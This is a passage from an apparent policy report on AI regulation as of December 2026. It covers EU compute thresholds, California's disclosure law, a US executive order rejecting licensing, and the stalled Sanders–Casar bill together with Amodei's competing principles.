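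Someone can give both answers without contradicting themselves if they believe, for instance, that AI will also prevent other disasters. But the survey came before the incidents of 2026. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest that opinion in the companies has since become more cautious, though the signers are not a random sample.

### The law in December 2026

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. The European Union requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks. This is the same threshold as the bill's, but it triggers these duties instead of a halt. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one plan to satisfy that law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions, which suggests that developers can easily comply on paper without making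 their systems safer.

American federal policy takes the opposite approach. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects what the administration considers burdensome regulation and rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model. On the day of the White House accord, Trump told officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. If that usage spreads, any law Congress passes against superintelligence will have to define the term narrowly enough to exclude ordinary chatbots.

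Sanders and Casar's bill has not left committee in either house. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) called it a sweeping proposal when Sanders introduced it in September, and Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Amodei's principles have a better chance of becoming law because a company that would have to obey them supports them. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI to remain free to sue. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.
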